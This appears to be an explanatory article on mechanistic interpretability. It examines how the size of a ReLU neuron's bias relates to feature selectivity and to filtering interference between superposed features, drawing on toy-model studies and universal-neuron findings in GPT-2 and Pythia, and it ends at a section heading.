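# Neuron bias magnitude as a signal of feature selectivity and interference filtering

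## ReLU neurons, thresholds and features that share a layer

The bias of an artificial neuron is a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted input before it produces an output. Training sets the bias together with the weights, and anyone who has the network's parameters can look it up. This makes it attractive to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations, because finding out what a neuron responds to usually takes many inputs and a good deal of judgement. In some small networks, the neurons with clearly negative biases respond to a single property of the input. It is harder to say how much researchers can infer about a neuron, or the layer around it, from the bias alone, and the answer depends on how networks store information.

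### One neuron and its threshold

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and usually applies a nonlinear function to the result. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output coordinate of the linear part. A neuron with weight vector w and bias b multiplies each entry of the input x by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the bias. The result, w·x + b, is the neuron's pre-activation. The most common nonlinear function in work on this subject is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

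Take a neuron with two inputs, weights 0.8 and 0.6, and a bias of −0.5. The input (1, 0) gives a weighted sum of 0.8 and a pre-activation of 0.3, so the neuron fires with an output of 0.3. The input (0.5, 0) gives 0.4, which the bias pulls down to −0.1, and the ReLU turns that into zero. The neuron fires exactly when w·x is greater than 0.5, that is, greater than −b. This is the sense in which a ReLU bias sets a threshold: a more negative bias means a higher bar for the weighted input. (Weights of 8 and 6 with a bias of −5 would put the line between firing and silence in the same place.)

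This neuron's threshold applies to the sum of its weighted inputs, so two weak inputs can cross it together when neither would alone. The input (0.5, 0.5), for example, gives a sum of 0.7, and the neuron fires. The negative bias also shrinks everything that gets through, so the full-strength input (1, 0) gives a sum of 0.8 but an output of only 0.3. With a bias of +0.5, the neuron would fire even on an input of zeros. If its inputs were never negative, it would always fire, and the ReLU would do nothing.

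A neuron's firing rate is the fraction of inputs on which its pre-activation is above zero. It depends on both the bias and the data, because strong inputs exceed a given threshold more often than weak ones.

### Features, and neurons that respond to one or several

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve in an image. No much more precise definition is generally accepted. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which underlies much of the later theory, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network has learned but people have not discovered. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property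 that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. In their review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal requirement. They define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activations that predicts a concept and also affects how the network behaves with respect to it.

Toy models avoid the problem because their data is synthetic. Each coordinate is one feature by construction, so the experimenter knows every feature.

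A monosemantic neuron fires for only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it reaches a large activation on two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the behaviour associated with each. Elhage and colleagues remark that neurons matching one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models.

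Selectivity is the degree to which a neuron responds to only one feature. A neuron can fire rarely without being selective. One that fires on one input in ten thousand may still respond to ten unrelated features, and a selective neuron may fire on half of all inputs if its feature is common.

### Why features overlap

In the simplest account of how a layer stores features, each feature has its own direction in the layer's activation space. When several features are active, the layer's state is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a layer represents more than d features, so some of their directions must overlap.

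Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colour. Red, green and blue need three dimensions to have perpendicular directions, but they can share a plane if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The readout for red is the dot product of a colour's position with the red direction. At full strength, pure red gives 1 and pure green gives −1/2, even though green contains no red. This false response is interference, which occurs when one feature affects the readout of another because their directions overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the readout of a feature in general as its own signal plus a cross-talk term for every other active feature. Each cross-talk term is the other feature's strength times the overlap between its direction and the readout direction.

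Interference can make features unrecoverable. In the colour example, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point of the plane, so no decoder could distinguish them. The collision disappears if at most two of the three primaries are ever present at once. So the interference from superposition is tolerable when the data is sparse, meaning that feature density, the probability that a given feature is active in an input, is low. The potential gain is large because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

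Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a pigeonhole argument for this, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. Overlap between feature directions also implies polysemanticity, because the dot product of two directions is a sum over neurons and can be nonzero only if at least one neuron has a nonzero entry for both features.

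Neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't interfere, as Shi and colleagues show with two features and two neurons. Each feature starts on its own neuron's axis, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron's value now depends on both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and rotating back recovers the original features. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that perpendicular features that aren't aligned with the neuron axes make neurons polysemantic with very little interference.

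A ReLU makes it less likely that a neuron will respond to several features when the layer has room to separate them. It acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes differ from other directions and form what researchers call a privileged basis. Training therefore tends to align features with neurons, but some tasks favor neurons that mix features. For example, a ReLU layer can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y and taking the difference. Its neurons would then respond to both numbers, even though the layer has only two quantities to store. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a layer is crowded, and any claim about what a bias reveals has to specify whether it concerns the neuron or the layer.

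### A bias for each feature

Most of what researchers know about biases and interference comes from two toy set-ups, and the word "bias" refers to different things in them.

Elhage and colleagues wanted to see whether a network would learn superposition if it had too few dimensions. Their data vector x has n coordinates, one per feature. Each coordinate is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so the feature density is 1 − S. The network compresses x into a smaller vector h = Wx with m dimensions, and then tries to rebuild it:

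x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x', with more weight on features that the experimenter has declared important. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the same column reads the feature back out. Written out for a single output unit, the pre-activation is

|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

where the first term is the signal, the sum is the interference from all other features, and the last term is the bias. The target for unit i is feature i, so nobody has to find out what the unit is for. Its bias is a readout bias, one number per feature.

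A threshold can filter out interference between features that share dimensions. With sparse data, training arranges five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. If the directions have length 1 and one feature is fully active, its two neighbours on the pentagon each receive interference of about 0.31, and the two features further away each receive about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values, but removing the positive ones takes a negative bias, which is roughly why training tends to push these biases below zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same formula with a threshold set by hand. In their example, 50 features share 25 dimensions and six of them are active. A bias of −6/7 on every output unit leaves exactly those six units above zero.

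This network can also have positive biases. Suppose training gives a feature no direction because there is no room for it. The output of its unit is then a constant, and the constant with the lowest squared error is the feature's average value, which is half its density. A feature that is active 10% of the time would get a bias of +0.05. The sign of a readout bias can therefore depend on whether the network represents the feature, even within one layer.

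This set-up cannot show how a hidden neuron's bias relates to its selectivity, because the hidden vector h has no ReLU and no bias. Rotating h and adjusting W to match leaves the network's output unchanged, so the individual coordinates of h have no special meaning, and Elhage and colleagues generally keep the word "neuron" for axes that a nonlinearity singles out. They also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which produced both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They left out hidden biases there too, because training made them all positive and so moved the neurons into the range where a ReLU changes nothing. This happened because the task was to copy the input, which a hidden ReLU only makes harder.

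### A bias for each neuron

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied a network whose hidden ReLU has real work to do. They start from a vector f of 512 features. In their standard setting each feature is active with probability 1/64, so a typical input contains eight of them. A fixed random matrix P squeezes the 512 features into 64 numbers, and the network only ever receives the result, x = Pf. It then computes

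h = ReLU(L₁x + b), y = L₂h

where L₁ and L₂ are learned matrices and the output has no bias. In the main task y has to reproduce f. In two further tasks the network must produce a different random projection of the features, or the absolute difference between two feature vectors.

The features overlap here too, but training cannot change how they overlap, because P is random and fixed. The network is trained to undo this overlap, which is already in its input. Jermyn and colleagues could choose any width for the hidden layer and mostly used 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features. The pigeonhole argument does not apply to a layer that wide, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain its polysemantic neurons.

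Each entry of b now belongs to a hidden neuron, and nothing in the architecture assigns that neuron to a feature, so the experimenter has to find out which features it responds to. Jermyn and colleagues feed in each feature alone at full strength, record how strongly the neuron fires for each, and divide the largest response by the sum of all the responses (plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero). A neuron that fires for only one feature scores 1, and one that fires equally for two scores 0.5. They generally call a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. By this measure, the monosemantic neurons in their networks had moderately negative biases.

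This score already reflects the bias, because it is computed from activations after the threshold is applied. For example, a neuron whose weighted inputs from three features are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, with a bias of zero. With a bias of −0.35, only the strongest feature activates the neuron, and the same weights score 1. The test also presents features one at a time. If the two weaker features occur together, their sum of 0.5 exceeds the threshold of 0.35, and this supposedly monosemantic neuron fires when its own feature is absent. How much that matters depends on how often features occur together, and therefore on their density.

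This set-up is closer to a real language model than the other one. Transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots, contain blocks called multi-layer perceptrons, which Barez and colleagues write in their classical form as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The vector b₁ holds one bias per hidden neuron, and researchers don't start with a list of features to test. The original transformer used a ReLU for σ. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use smoother gated functions with no sharp cut at zero, so treating the bias as a threshold is at best an approximation for them.

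### Three readings of a large negative bias

A large negative bias can be read in three ways. It may indicate a selective neuron, which fires for a single feature and stays silent when others overlap with it faintly. It may instead indicate a crowded layer, in which many features share few dimensions and each neuron needs a high threshold to filter out their combined interference. The third reading is that we can't interpret the bias until we know the length of the neuron's weight vector and how the network normalizes the neuron's input.

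## How a negative bias removes interference, and what sets its size

All three readings depend on the same mechanism, in which a negative bias pushes interference below zero and the ReLU removes it. This is easiest to study in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, where a little algebra shows how each readout bias affects the training loss. Claims about hidden neurons in trained networks require separate evidence.

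### The loss, term by term

Elhage and colleagues split the squared error by the number of active features in the input. With n equally important features, the loss is

L = Sⁿ L₀ + (1 − S) Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿ Lₙ

S is the probability that a feature is absent, and Lₖ is the loss from inputs with exactly k active features. With five features and a density of 0.1, 59% of inputs have no active features, 33% have one and 8% have more. As the data becomes sparser, L₀ and L₁ dominate the total loss.

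On an empty input every target is zero and every pre-activation equals the unit's bias, so

L₀ = Σᵢ ReLU(bᵢ)²

A positive bias makes the unit's output positive even when its feature is absent. The resulting loss grows with the square of the bias, while a negative bias of any size adds nothing to this term.

For inputs with a single active feature at full strength, the loss has two parts:

L₁ = Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

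The first part is the error in each feature's own unit, which is zero if the unit's response to its feature, |Wᵢ|² + bᵢ, is exactly 1. The second part is interference. When feature i is active, unit j should output zero, but it receives the overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ.

In a network without the ReLU, the corresponding interference term is (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)². Every overlap, positive or negative, adds to the loss, and such a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU removes the penalty for negative overlaps, and a negative bias also removes it for small positive ones. An overlap of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the loss when the bias is zero, 0.01 when the bias is −0.2, and nothing once the bias reaches −0.3.

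Experiments by Elhage and colleagues match this account. As they made the data sparser, the extra features first settled in pairs with opposite directions. The overlap within such a pair is negative, so the ReLU can remove it without a negative bias. Negative biases appeared only at high sparsity, together with positive interference. Superposition by itself therefore doesn't require a negative bias, since a layer can hold two features per dimension in opposite pairs with every bias at zero.

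The interference term also affects the weights. Once a unit has a threshold, overlaps cause error only when they exceed it, and the error grows with the overlap, so training has a reason to keep overlaps under a ceiling. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note with preliminary results, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained the same kind of network to convergence at a density of 0.001. The overlaps formed no clean geometric pattern, but they seemed to have an upper bound. The note doesn't explain the bound. A threshold shared by all the units would explain it, though nobody seems to have checked whether the bound matches the biases.

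### The cost to the true signal

The same bias also shrinks the true signal. If Wᵢ has length 1 and the bias is −0.24, a fully active feature produces 0.76 instead of 1, and the own-feature term rises from zero to 0.24², or about 0.058. Weaker features lose a larger fraction of their strength. A feature at strength 0.5 produces 0.26, and one at 0.2 produces 0. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the unit outputs 0 for 24% of its feature's occurrences and too low a value for the rest.

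Training can undo part of this damage by scaling up the weights and bias. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If W grows by a factor of √α and b by a factor of α, every output grows by α, and exactly the same units fire as before. In their example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, a threshold of 6/7 leaves the surviving outputs too small, and scaling with α = 7/3 brings them back towards 1. The rescaled network has a bias of −2 where the original had −6/7, but both filter identically, so comparing raw biases between networks can mislead.

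Rescaling restores strong signals but not the ones that fell below the threshold. A weak instance of the feature and a strong instance of a distractor can produce the same pre-activation, and no choice of scale or bias separates them.

### The best bias for one readout

A small example shows how the two effects balance. Suppose a readout unit has a response of 1 to its own feature and a response of g to each of m other features, the distractors (m counts distractors here, not dimensions). All the features are binary and equally common, and no two are ever active together.

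When the unit's own feature is active, the output is 1 + b and the squared error is b². When a distractor is active, the output should be zero but is g + b, as long as b lies between −g and 0. In units of the probability that any one feature is active, the expected squared error is

E(b) = b² + m(g + b)²

Its derivative, 2b + 2m(g + b), is zero at

b = −mg/(m + 1)

and the error there is mg²/(m + 1), compared with mg² when the bias is zero.

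| Overlap g | Distractors m | Best bias | Error at zero bias | Error at best bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 4 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.072 |
| 0.3 | 20 | −0.286 | 1.80 | 0.086 |
| 0.6 | 4 | −0.48 | 1.44 | 0.288 |

With four distractors, the best bias cuts the error by a factor of five. Each distractor still produces an output of 0.06, because removing that remainder would add more error through lost signal than it would eliminate.

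The size of the best bias depends far more on the overlap than on the number of distractors. Doubling the overlap doubles the bias. With an overlap of 0.3, going from four distractors to twenty moves the bias only from −0.24 to −0.286, and no number of them could push it beyond −0.3, because that would already remove all the interference. The count matters more when it is small. With a single distractor, the best bias is only half the size of the overlap. Distractors with small overlaps have no effect if stronger ones have already set the threshold. Adding a hundred features with an overlap of 0.05 to the four with an overlap of 0.3 would leave the best bias at −0.24.

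The frequency of the distractors affects the bias in the same way as their number. If each distractor is r times as common as the unit's own feature, mr replaces m in the formula. A feature five times as common as each of its four distractors gets a bias of −0.13 instead of −0.24, because the bias distorts a frequent signal more often. Of two units with the same overlaps, the one with the rarer feature should have the more negative bias.

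These numbers assume binary features and fixed weights. If feature strengths are instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, most interference is weaker than g, and the best bias for an overlap of 0.3 shrinks to about −0.16 with four distractors and −0.23 with twenty. If training can scale all the responses in the binary example, it can eliminate the error. Multiplying them by 1/(1 − g), or 1.43 for g = 0.3, and setting the bias to −0.43 gives an output of 1 for the feature and 0 for every distractor, however many there are.

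### When many features are active at once

The example leaves out inputs in which interference adds up. Two distractors that occur together would produce interference of 0.6, and a bias of −0.24 would still leave 0.36.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues worked out when a threshold can still handle interference between binary features. They require only that exactly the right units fire, which is less demanding than accurate reconstruction. If at most k features are active, the threshold −bᵢ must be at least as large as the strongest interference that k other features can together produce in unit i. It must also be smaller than the unit's response to its own feature, |Wᵢ|², after k − 1 other features have reduced that response as much as they can. A suitable bias exists only if the first limit is below the second.

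In the example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7. With up to three active features, interference on an inactive feature is at most 3/7 and an active feature's response is at least 5/7, so any threshold between these values always works. With four active features, both limits equal 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. The threshold of 6/7 in the illustration with six active features therefore suits that particular input. It could fail on another input with only two active features. If their overlap is −1/7, each lowers the other's pre-activation to exactly zero and neither unit fires.

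Such worst cases limit the number of active features to roughly the square root of the number of dimensions d. Most inputs are kinder, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If features are active at random, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a suitable bias identifies all of them with high probability as long as their expected number stays well below d/log n. The bias in the proof is

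bᵢ = −½|Wᵢ|² − p Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢ·Wⱼ

where p is the feature density. The sum, multiplied by p, is the average interference, which the bias cancels. The other term puts the threshold halfway between the unit's responses to an absent and a present feature. When the directions have length 1 and add up to zero, this gives every unit the same bias, −½ + k/n, where k is now the expected number of active features.

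This bias is about half the size of the signal, no matter how weak the interference is. It can be that large because the theorem is about which units fire, and doubling the output afterwards restores the strength of a binary feature. When the goal is to reconstruct graded features, a higher threshold erases more of their weak instances, so training should favor a bias only as large as the interference requires.

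How large that is in a big network is one of the questions in the work of Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. They trained the network of Elhage and colleagues on up to 65,536 features. Their main experiments use 10,000, of which 50 are active on average, with strengths uniform between 0 and 2. At this scale a unit receives interference from dozens of features at once, and Guo and colleagues approximate the total as Gaussian noise with mean zero. When there are far more features than dimensions, its variance is roughly

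σ² = (active features × average squared strength) / d

If the layer is wide enough for this noise to be small, and only a tiny fraction of features is active, the best bias for a represented feature is approximately

b = −σ √(2 log(n/E))

where E is the average number of active features. The threshold sits a few standard deviations above the average interference, so that only rare peaks get through.

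In the formula, as in the four-distractor example, the bias is proportional to the strength of the interference, so a layer four times as wide needs a bias half as large. The total number of features affects the bias only through the square root of a logarithm. With 50 features active at a time, going from 10,000 features to a million raises that factor from about 3.3 to 4.5. The number of features active at once has a stronger effect because it increases the interference. Adding features while keeping the same fraction active would therefore increase the bias considerably, but adding ever rarer ones would barely change it.

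According to the same analysis, training also adjusts the weights, making the direction vectors of represented features slightly longer than 1. This raises each unit's response to its own feature. For strengths between 0 and 2, the amount added per unit of strength is three quarters of the size of the bias. As a result, a feature of strength 4/3 is reproduced correctly on average, while weaker features come out too weak and stronger ones too strong.

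Guo and colleagues also found that interference after training isn't quite Gaussian in wider layers. In a variant that forces all directions to have equal length, the distribution is skewed toward negative values and has a thinner positive tail than a Gaussian with the same variance. Only the positive tail exceeds the threshold, so this shape lowers the loss without reducing the total amount of interference.

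When some features are more common than others, the common ones have less negative biases. One reason, seen in the example with fixed overlaps, is that shrinking a frequent signal adds a lot of error. Guo and colleagues add that training gives a more common feature a larger share of the dimensions, so it receives less interference and needs less filtering. Their approximation correctly predicts the direction of this effect in trained networks but overestimates its size. Two units in the same layer can therefore have different biases because one feature occurs more often, even if each unit serves exactly one feature.

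### Features without a direction

A layer may also give some features no direction. The best bias for such a feature's unit is the feature's mean value, pv, where p is the probability that the feature is active and v is its average strength when active. In the earlier example, this mean was +0.05.

Elhage and colleagues show a network with 20 features and five dimensions in which the five most important features each have their own dimension and a bias of zero, while the other 15 have positive biases equal to their means. The biases correctly separate these two groups of features, but none of them filters out interference.

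Very sparse data weakens this pattern. Guo and colleagues derive the same optimum, pv, but report that the biases of unrepresented features in their trained networks usually end up negative. A unit with no direction and a negative bias outputs zero on every input. A small change in the bias then doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and training stops correcting it. All the biases in these experiments started at zero and all the directions at length 1, so presumably many biases became negative while there was still interference to filter, and stayed negative after their directions shrank to zero.

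This adds almost nothing to the network's error. Setting the bias to the mean instead lowers the squared error by p²v². At a density of 0.1 and an average strength of 0.5, the error falls from 0.0333 to 0.0308, a reduction of 7.5%. In the experiments with 10,000 features, where the density is 0.005 and the average strength is 1, the reduction is about 0.4%. So on sparse data, a unit with a negative readout bias can be one that filters interference or one that the network has silenced altogether. The length of the feature's direction distinguishes the two cases.

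The number of features left without a direction depends on the layer's width. Representing one more feature adds interference to all the others, and this added interference shrinks as the layer gets wider, while the error from leaving a feature out doesn't depend on width. Guo and colleagues found that in narrow layers, even identical features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with almost none. The biases split the same way and are nearly equal within each group. Above a critical width, which grows roughly as E log(n/E), the groups merge, and every feature has a direction and nearly the same bias. With n = 10,000 features and E = 50 active at a time, the groups had merged by about 350 dimensions.

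The critical width has nearly the same form as the limit that Ivanitskiy and colleagues derived for random inputs, where the number of active features had to stay well below d/log n. Guo and colleagues point out this parallel with the limits of thresholding. When a layer is too narrow for a threshold to separate its features, the trained layer also doesn't represent all of them.

### Interference that helps

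The analysis so far applies to features that are independent or never active together. Real features often occur together in predictable ways, and this changes the purpose of the bias.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on words from Wikipedia. After removing common function words, they took the 10,000 most frequent words and recorded which appeared in each passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each word is one binary feature, so the experimenters still know every feature, but the correlations between features come from real text. The network compresses each passage's word list into far fewer dimensions, 1,000 in one experiment, and reconstructs it through a ReLU with a bias for each word.

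For example, when "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its unit outputs 0.2, far below the target of 1. Words such as "December" and "day" have directions that overlap positively with that of "Christmas", so they raise the output when they occur alongside it. In 81% of the validation passages that contain "Christmas", this interference brings the output closer to 1 than it is when the word appears alone.

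The same overlaps could activate the "Christmas" unit in any passage about December, but the negative bias prevents this. As an invented example, suppose the word itself contributes 0.9, a typical seasonal context contributes 0.7, and the bias is −0.7. The unit then outputs 0.2 for the word alone, zero for the context alone, and 0.9 for the two together, so it responds strongly only when both are present. The drawback, which Prieto and colleagues note for the real network, is that the output is weak when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

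Reconstruction depends more on context for rarer words. The network barely reconstructs "Beatles" and the band members' surnames when they occur alone, but in ordinary passages it accounts for more than half of the variance of each. Interference from other words, such as "barometric", helps the unit for "mbar" (a measure of air pressure) in every validation passage that contains the word.

A small change to the earlier example shows why correlation alters the trade-off. Suppose that exactly one distractor is active whenever the unit's own feature is active, and that distractors also occur one at a time without it. The output is then 1 + g + b when the feature is present and g + b when a distractor occurs alone. A bias of −g makes both outputs correct, because it cancels the distractor's contribution in each case without reducing the true signal.

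Not every word depends this much on a threshold. Prieto and colleagues tested a network with 800 dimensions by training a separate decoder without a ReLU. Using a cut-off of 0.5 for recovery quality, they found that this decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. Interference can also cancel without a threshold. The twelve month names together contribute almost nothing to "Christmas", because their directions form a ring and contributions from opposite sides cancel.

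Training settings also affect the balance between filtering and relying on shared context. Filtering works best when each feature's direction has a length near 1, so the total squared length of the weights grows with the number of features. A network that relies on shared context needs a total only about equal to the number of dimensions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours relying on context, as does a narrow layer.

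When features are correlated, a negative bias is thus weaker evidence that a unit ignores other features. The bias for "Christmas" blocks December when the word is absent, but when the word is present, December supplies part of the output. Jermyn and colleagues tested hidden neurons by presenting each feature alone. A test like that would miss December's contribution, because December by itself stays below the threshold and produces no output.

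## First reading: a negative bias marks a neuron that responds to one feature

The best evidence that a negative bias marks a selective neuron comes from Jermyn and colleagues (2022), who compared the biases of hidden neurons with their selectivity.

### Biases of selective and unselective neurons

In their standard network, 1,024 hidden neurons recover 512 features from 64 numbers, with about eight features active in a typical input. The score r is a neuron's largest response to a single feature divided by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron counts as monosemantic if r is above 0.999, and the trained networks contain a large group of neurons with an r of 1.

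Jermyn and colleagues trained several copies of this network with different learning rates, and all of them reached the same loss. Each training batch was newly generated, so the copies also did equally well on unseen inputs. But in some copies many neurons fired for most of the 512 features, while in others hundreds of neurons each fired for only one. In the copy with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, for a total of 513 monosemantic neurons, about half the layer. The remaining four features had neurons with scores between 0.9 and 0.999.

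Jermyn and colleagues then ranked the neurons by score and compared their biases. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the most polysemantic ones had moderately positive biases. The neurons in between had biases close to zero and weights so small that they contributed little to the output. Copies with more monosemantic neurons also had a more negative average bias.

These biases started at small random values, and training alone produced the pattern. It also appeared when some features were much more common than others, and in the task of computing absolute differences. In that task the more monosemantic networks reached a lower loss as well. The pattern depends on sparse data. Once a typical input contained about 128 active features, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

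Jermyn and colleagues suggest that the negative biases remove interference from unrelated features. They see this as consistent with the earlier results of Elhage and colleagues, although the negative biases in that work belonged to readout units.

This is good evidence that the sign of the bias separates two kinds of neuron in these networks, but the evidence on magnitude is weaker. Jermyn and colleagues describe the biases of monosemantic neurons as moderate, and the neurons with the largest negative biases in one later network hardly ever fired.

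### What one neuron can do with an uncertain feature

To find out how the selective neurons work, Jermyn and colleagues took networks that were already highly monosemantic. They presented one feature at a time, raised its strength from 0 to 1, and recorded the output for that feature. (They had started the biases of these networks near −1, so the negative signs here are less surprising than in the first experiment.)

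Suppose a neuron's weighted input is g when its feature is present alone at full strength. At strength s the pre-activation is gs + b, where b is the bias, and the neuron switches on when s exceeds −b/g. In networks trained at a density of 1/64, the monosemantic neurons switched on at a strength of about 0.4. Jermyn and colleagues explain that a weak signal is more likely to come from interference by other active features than from the neuron's own feature, so it is better for the neuron to stay off.

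Above that point the output rises quickly towards the true strength but stays slightly below it. A network that minimises squared error should output the average of the possible true values, weighted by their probabilities. If an apparent strength of 0.6 is real nine times out of ten and pure interference the rest of the time, the best output is 0.54.

By a rough calculation, a switch-on level of 0.4 is about twice the standard deviation of the interference. The variance formula that Guo and colleagues used for their networks gives 8 × ⅓ / 64, or about 0.042, where ⅓ is the average square of strengths between 0 and 1. The standard deviation is then about 0.2. At a density of 1/256, only two features are active on average and the standard deviation falls to about 0.1. The observed switch-on level falls only to about 0.3, or three standard deviations.

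Jermyn and colleagues attribute the lower level to reduced interference. The level probably doesn't fall further because the neuron's own feature has also become rarer, and it takes stronger evidence to conclude that a rare feature is present.

The bias cannot produce this selectivity by itself. As *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out, changing a bias moves the cut-off but does not reorder the weighted inputs, so the weights must favour one feature before a bias can remove the others.

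Hidden neurons, like readout units, lose weak signals. A neuron that switches on at 0.4 misses 40% of its feature's occurrences when the feature appears alone.

### Two neurons for one feature

A single ReLU neuron can bend the output line only once. If that bend keeps the neuron's output at zero for low feature strengths, the rest of the line is straight and will be too high or too low over much of the range. A second neuron for the same feature allows a second bend.

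At a density of 1/64, the output for features with two neurons bent at strengths of about 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4 the neurons contributed nothing. Between 0.4 and 0.8 the output rose steeply, and above 0.8 it followed the true strength closely, with a small downward correction. Jermyn and colleagues interpret this as a rough classification in which apparent strengths below the first bend are probably interference, those above the second are probably real, and the steep stretch connects the two ranges. At a density of 1/256 the bends came earlier, at about 0.3 and 0.6.

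In an example with invented numbers, the first neuron adds 1.9 units of output for every unit of strength above 0.4. At a strength of 0.8, the output is 0.76, just under the true value. Alone, the first neuron would output 1.14 at full strength. The second neuron switches on at 0.8 and subtracts 0.9 units per unit of strength, which lowers the output at full strength to 0.96. Because the second neuron corrects the first, the pairs of monosemantic neurons for five features in the earlier network aren't simply duplicates.

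Two neurons can respond to the same single feature even though one has twice the threshold of the other. If their weights are equally large, the neuron with the higher threshold has a bias twice as negative. A more negative bias therefore doesn't mean a neuron is more selective, even among neurons that fit this reading.

The explanation covers only highly monosemantic networks trained to recover features. Jermyn and colleagues did not work out what the neurons do in the most polysemantic networks, which solve the task equally well.

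### Universal neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers cannot calculate r for its neurons, but they do have individual examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) presents neurons that respond to text in one language or to computer code, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated sequences of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes). These neurons are from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research.

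Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for a sign of monosemanticity that doesn't require a list of features. They reasoned that a neuron probably represents something meaningful if several networks learn it from different random starting points. They used open replications of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in two sizes with five random starting points each, and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

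Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through the models, calculated how strongly each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the four sister models, and kept the best match from each sister model. The best of thousands of correlations can be high by chance, so they also measured each neuron's best match with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. The average difference between the real and mixed matches is the neuron's excess correlation. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that this cut-off has no principled basis.

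Only 1.23% of neurons passed in the medium-sized GPT-2, 1.26% in Pythia and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but they did not test this on larger models.

Gurnee and colleagues then ranked the neurons in each layer on several statistics. Universal neurons typically had large weights and a large negative input bias for their layer. Their average pre-activation was well below zero, and they rarely fired. The weight measure is the sum of the squared lengths of a neuron's input and output weights. Gurnee and colleagues take a high value as a sign of importance, because weight decay penalised large weights throughout training. Before measuring biases, they folded the scale and shift of the preceding normalization layer into the neuron's weights and bias, so the measured values differ slightly from the stored parameters.

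The pre-activations of universal neurons also had high skew and kurtosis. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from extreme values. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal neurons had values close to these. According to Gurnee and colleagues, one would expect high values from monosemantic neurons, whose pre-activations are negative most of the time but which occasionally respond strongly.

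A simple model shows why one rare feature has this effect. Suppose a neuron receives bell-shaped background noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its feature, present in 1% of inputs, adds 6. The total then has a skew of about 1.3 and a kurtosis of about 9.6. If the neuron instead adds up small contributions from many independent features, the total approaches a bell curve.

Adding a constant to every pre-activation changes neither skew nor kurtosis, so these statistics provide evidence that doesn't follow automatically from the bias. The low firing rate is much less informative, because a large negative bias lowers it whatever the neuron responds to.

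Many universal neurons also had clear interpretations. Gurnee and colleagues inspected them by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests that each measured how much of a neuron's variance a simple description could explain. The most common type fires for a particular word or word fragment. Others fire, for example, in medical text or when the previous token contains a comma. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found neurons that respond most strongly to the letter alone and more weakly to tokens that begin with it.

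### From a rarely firing neuron to a selective one

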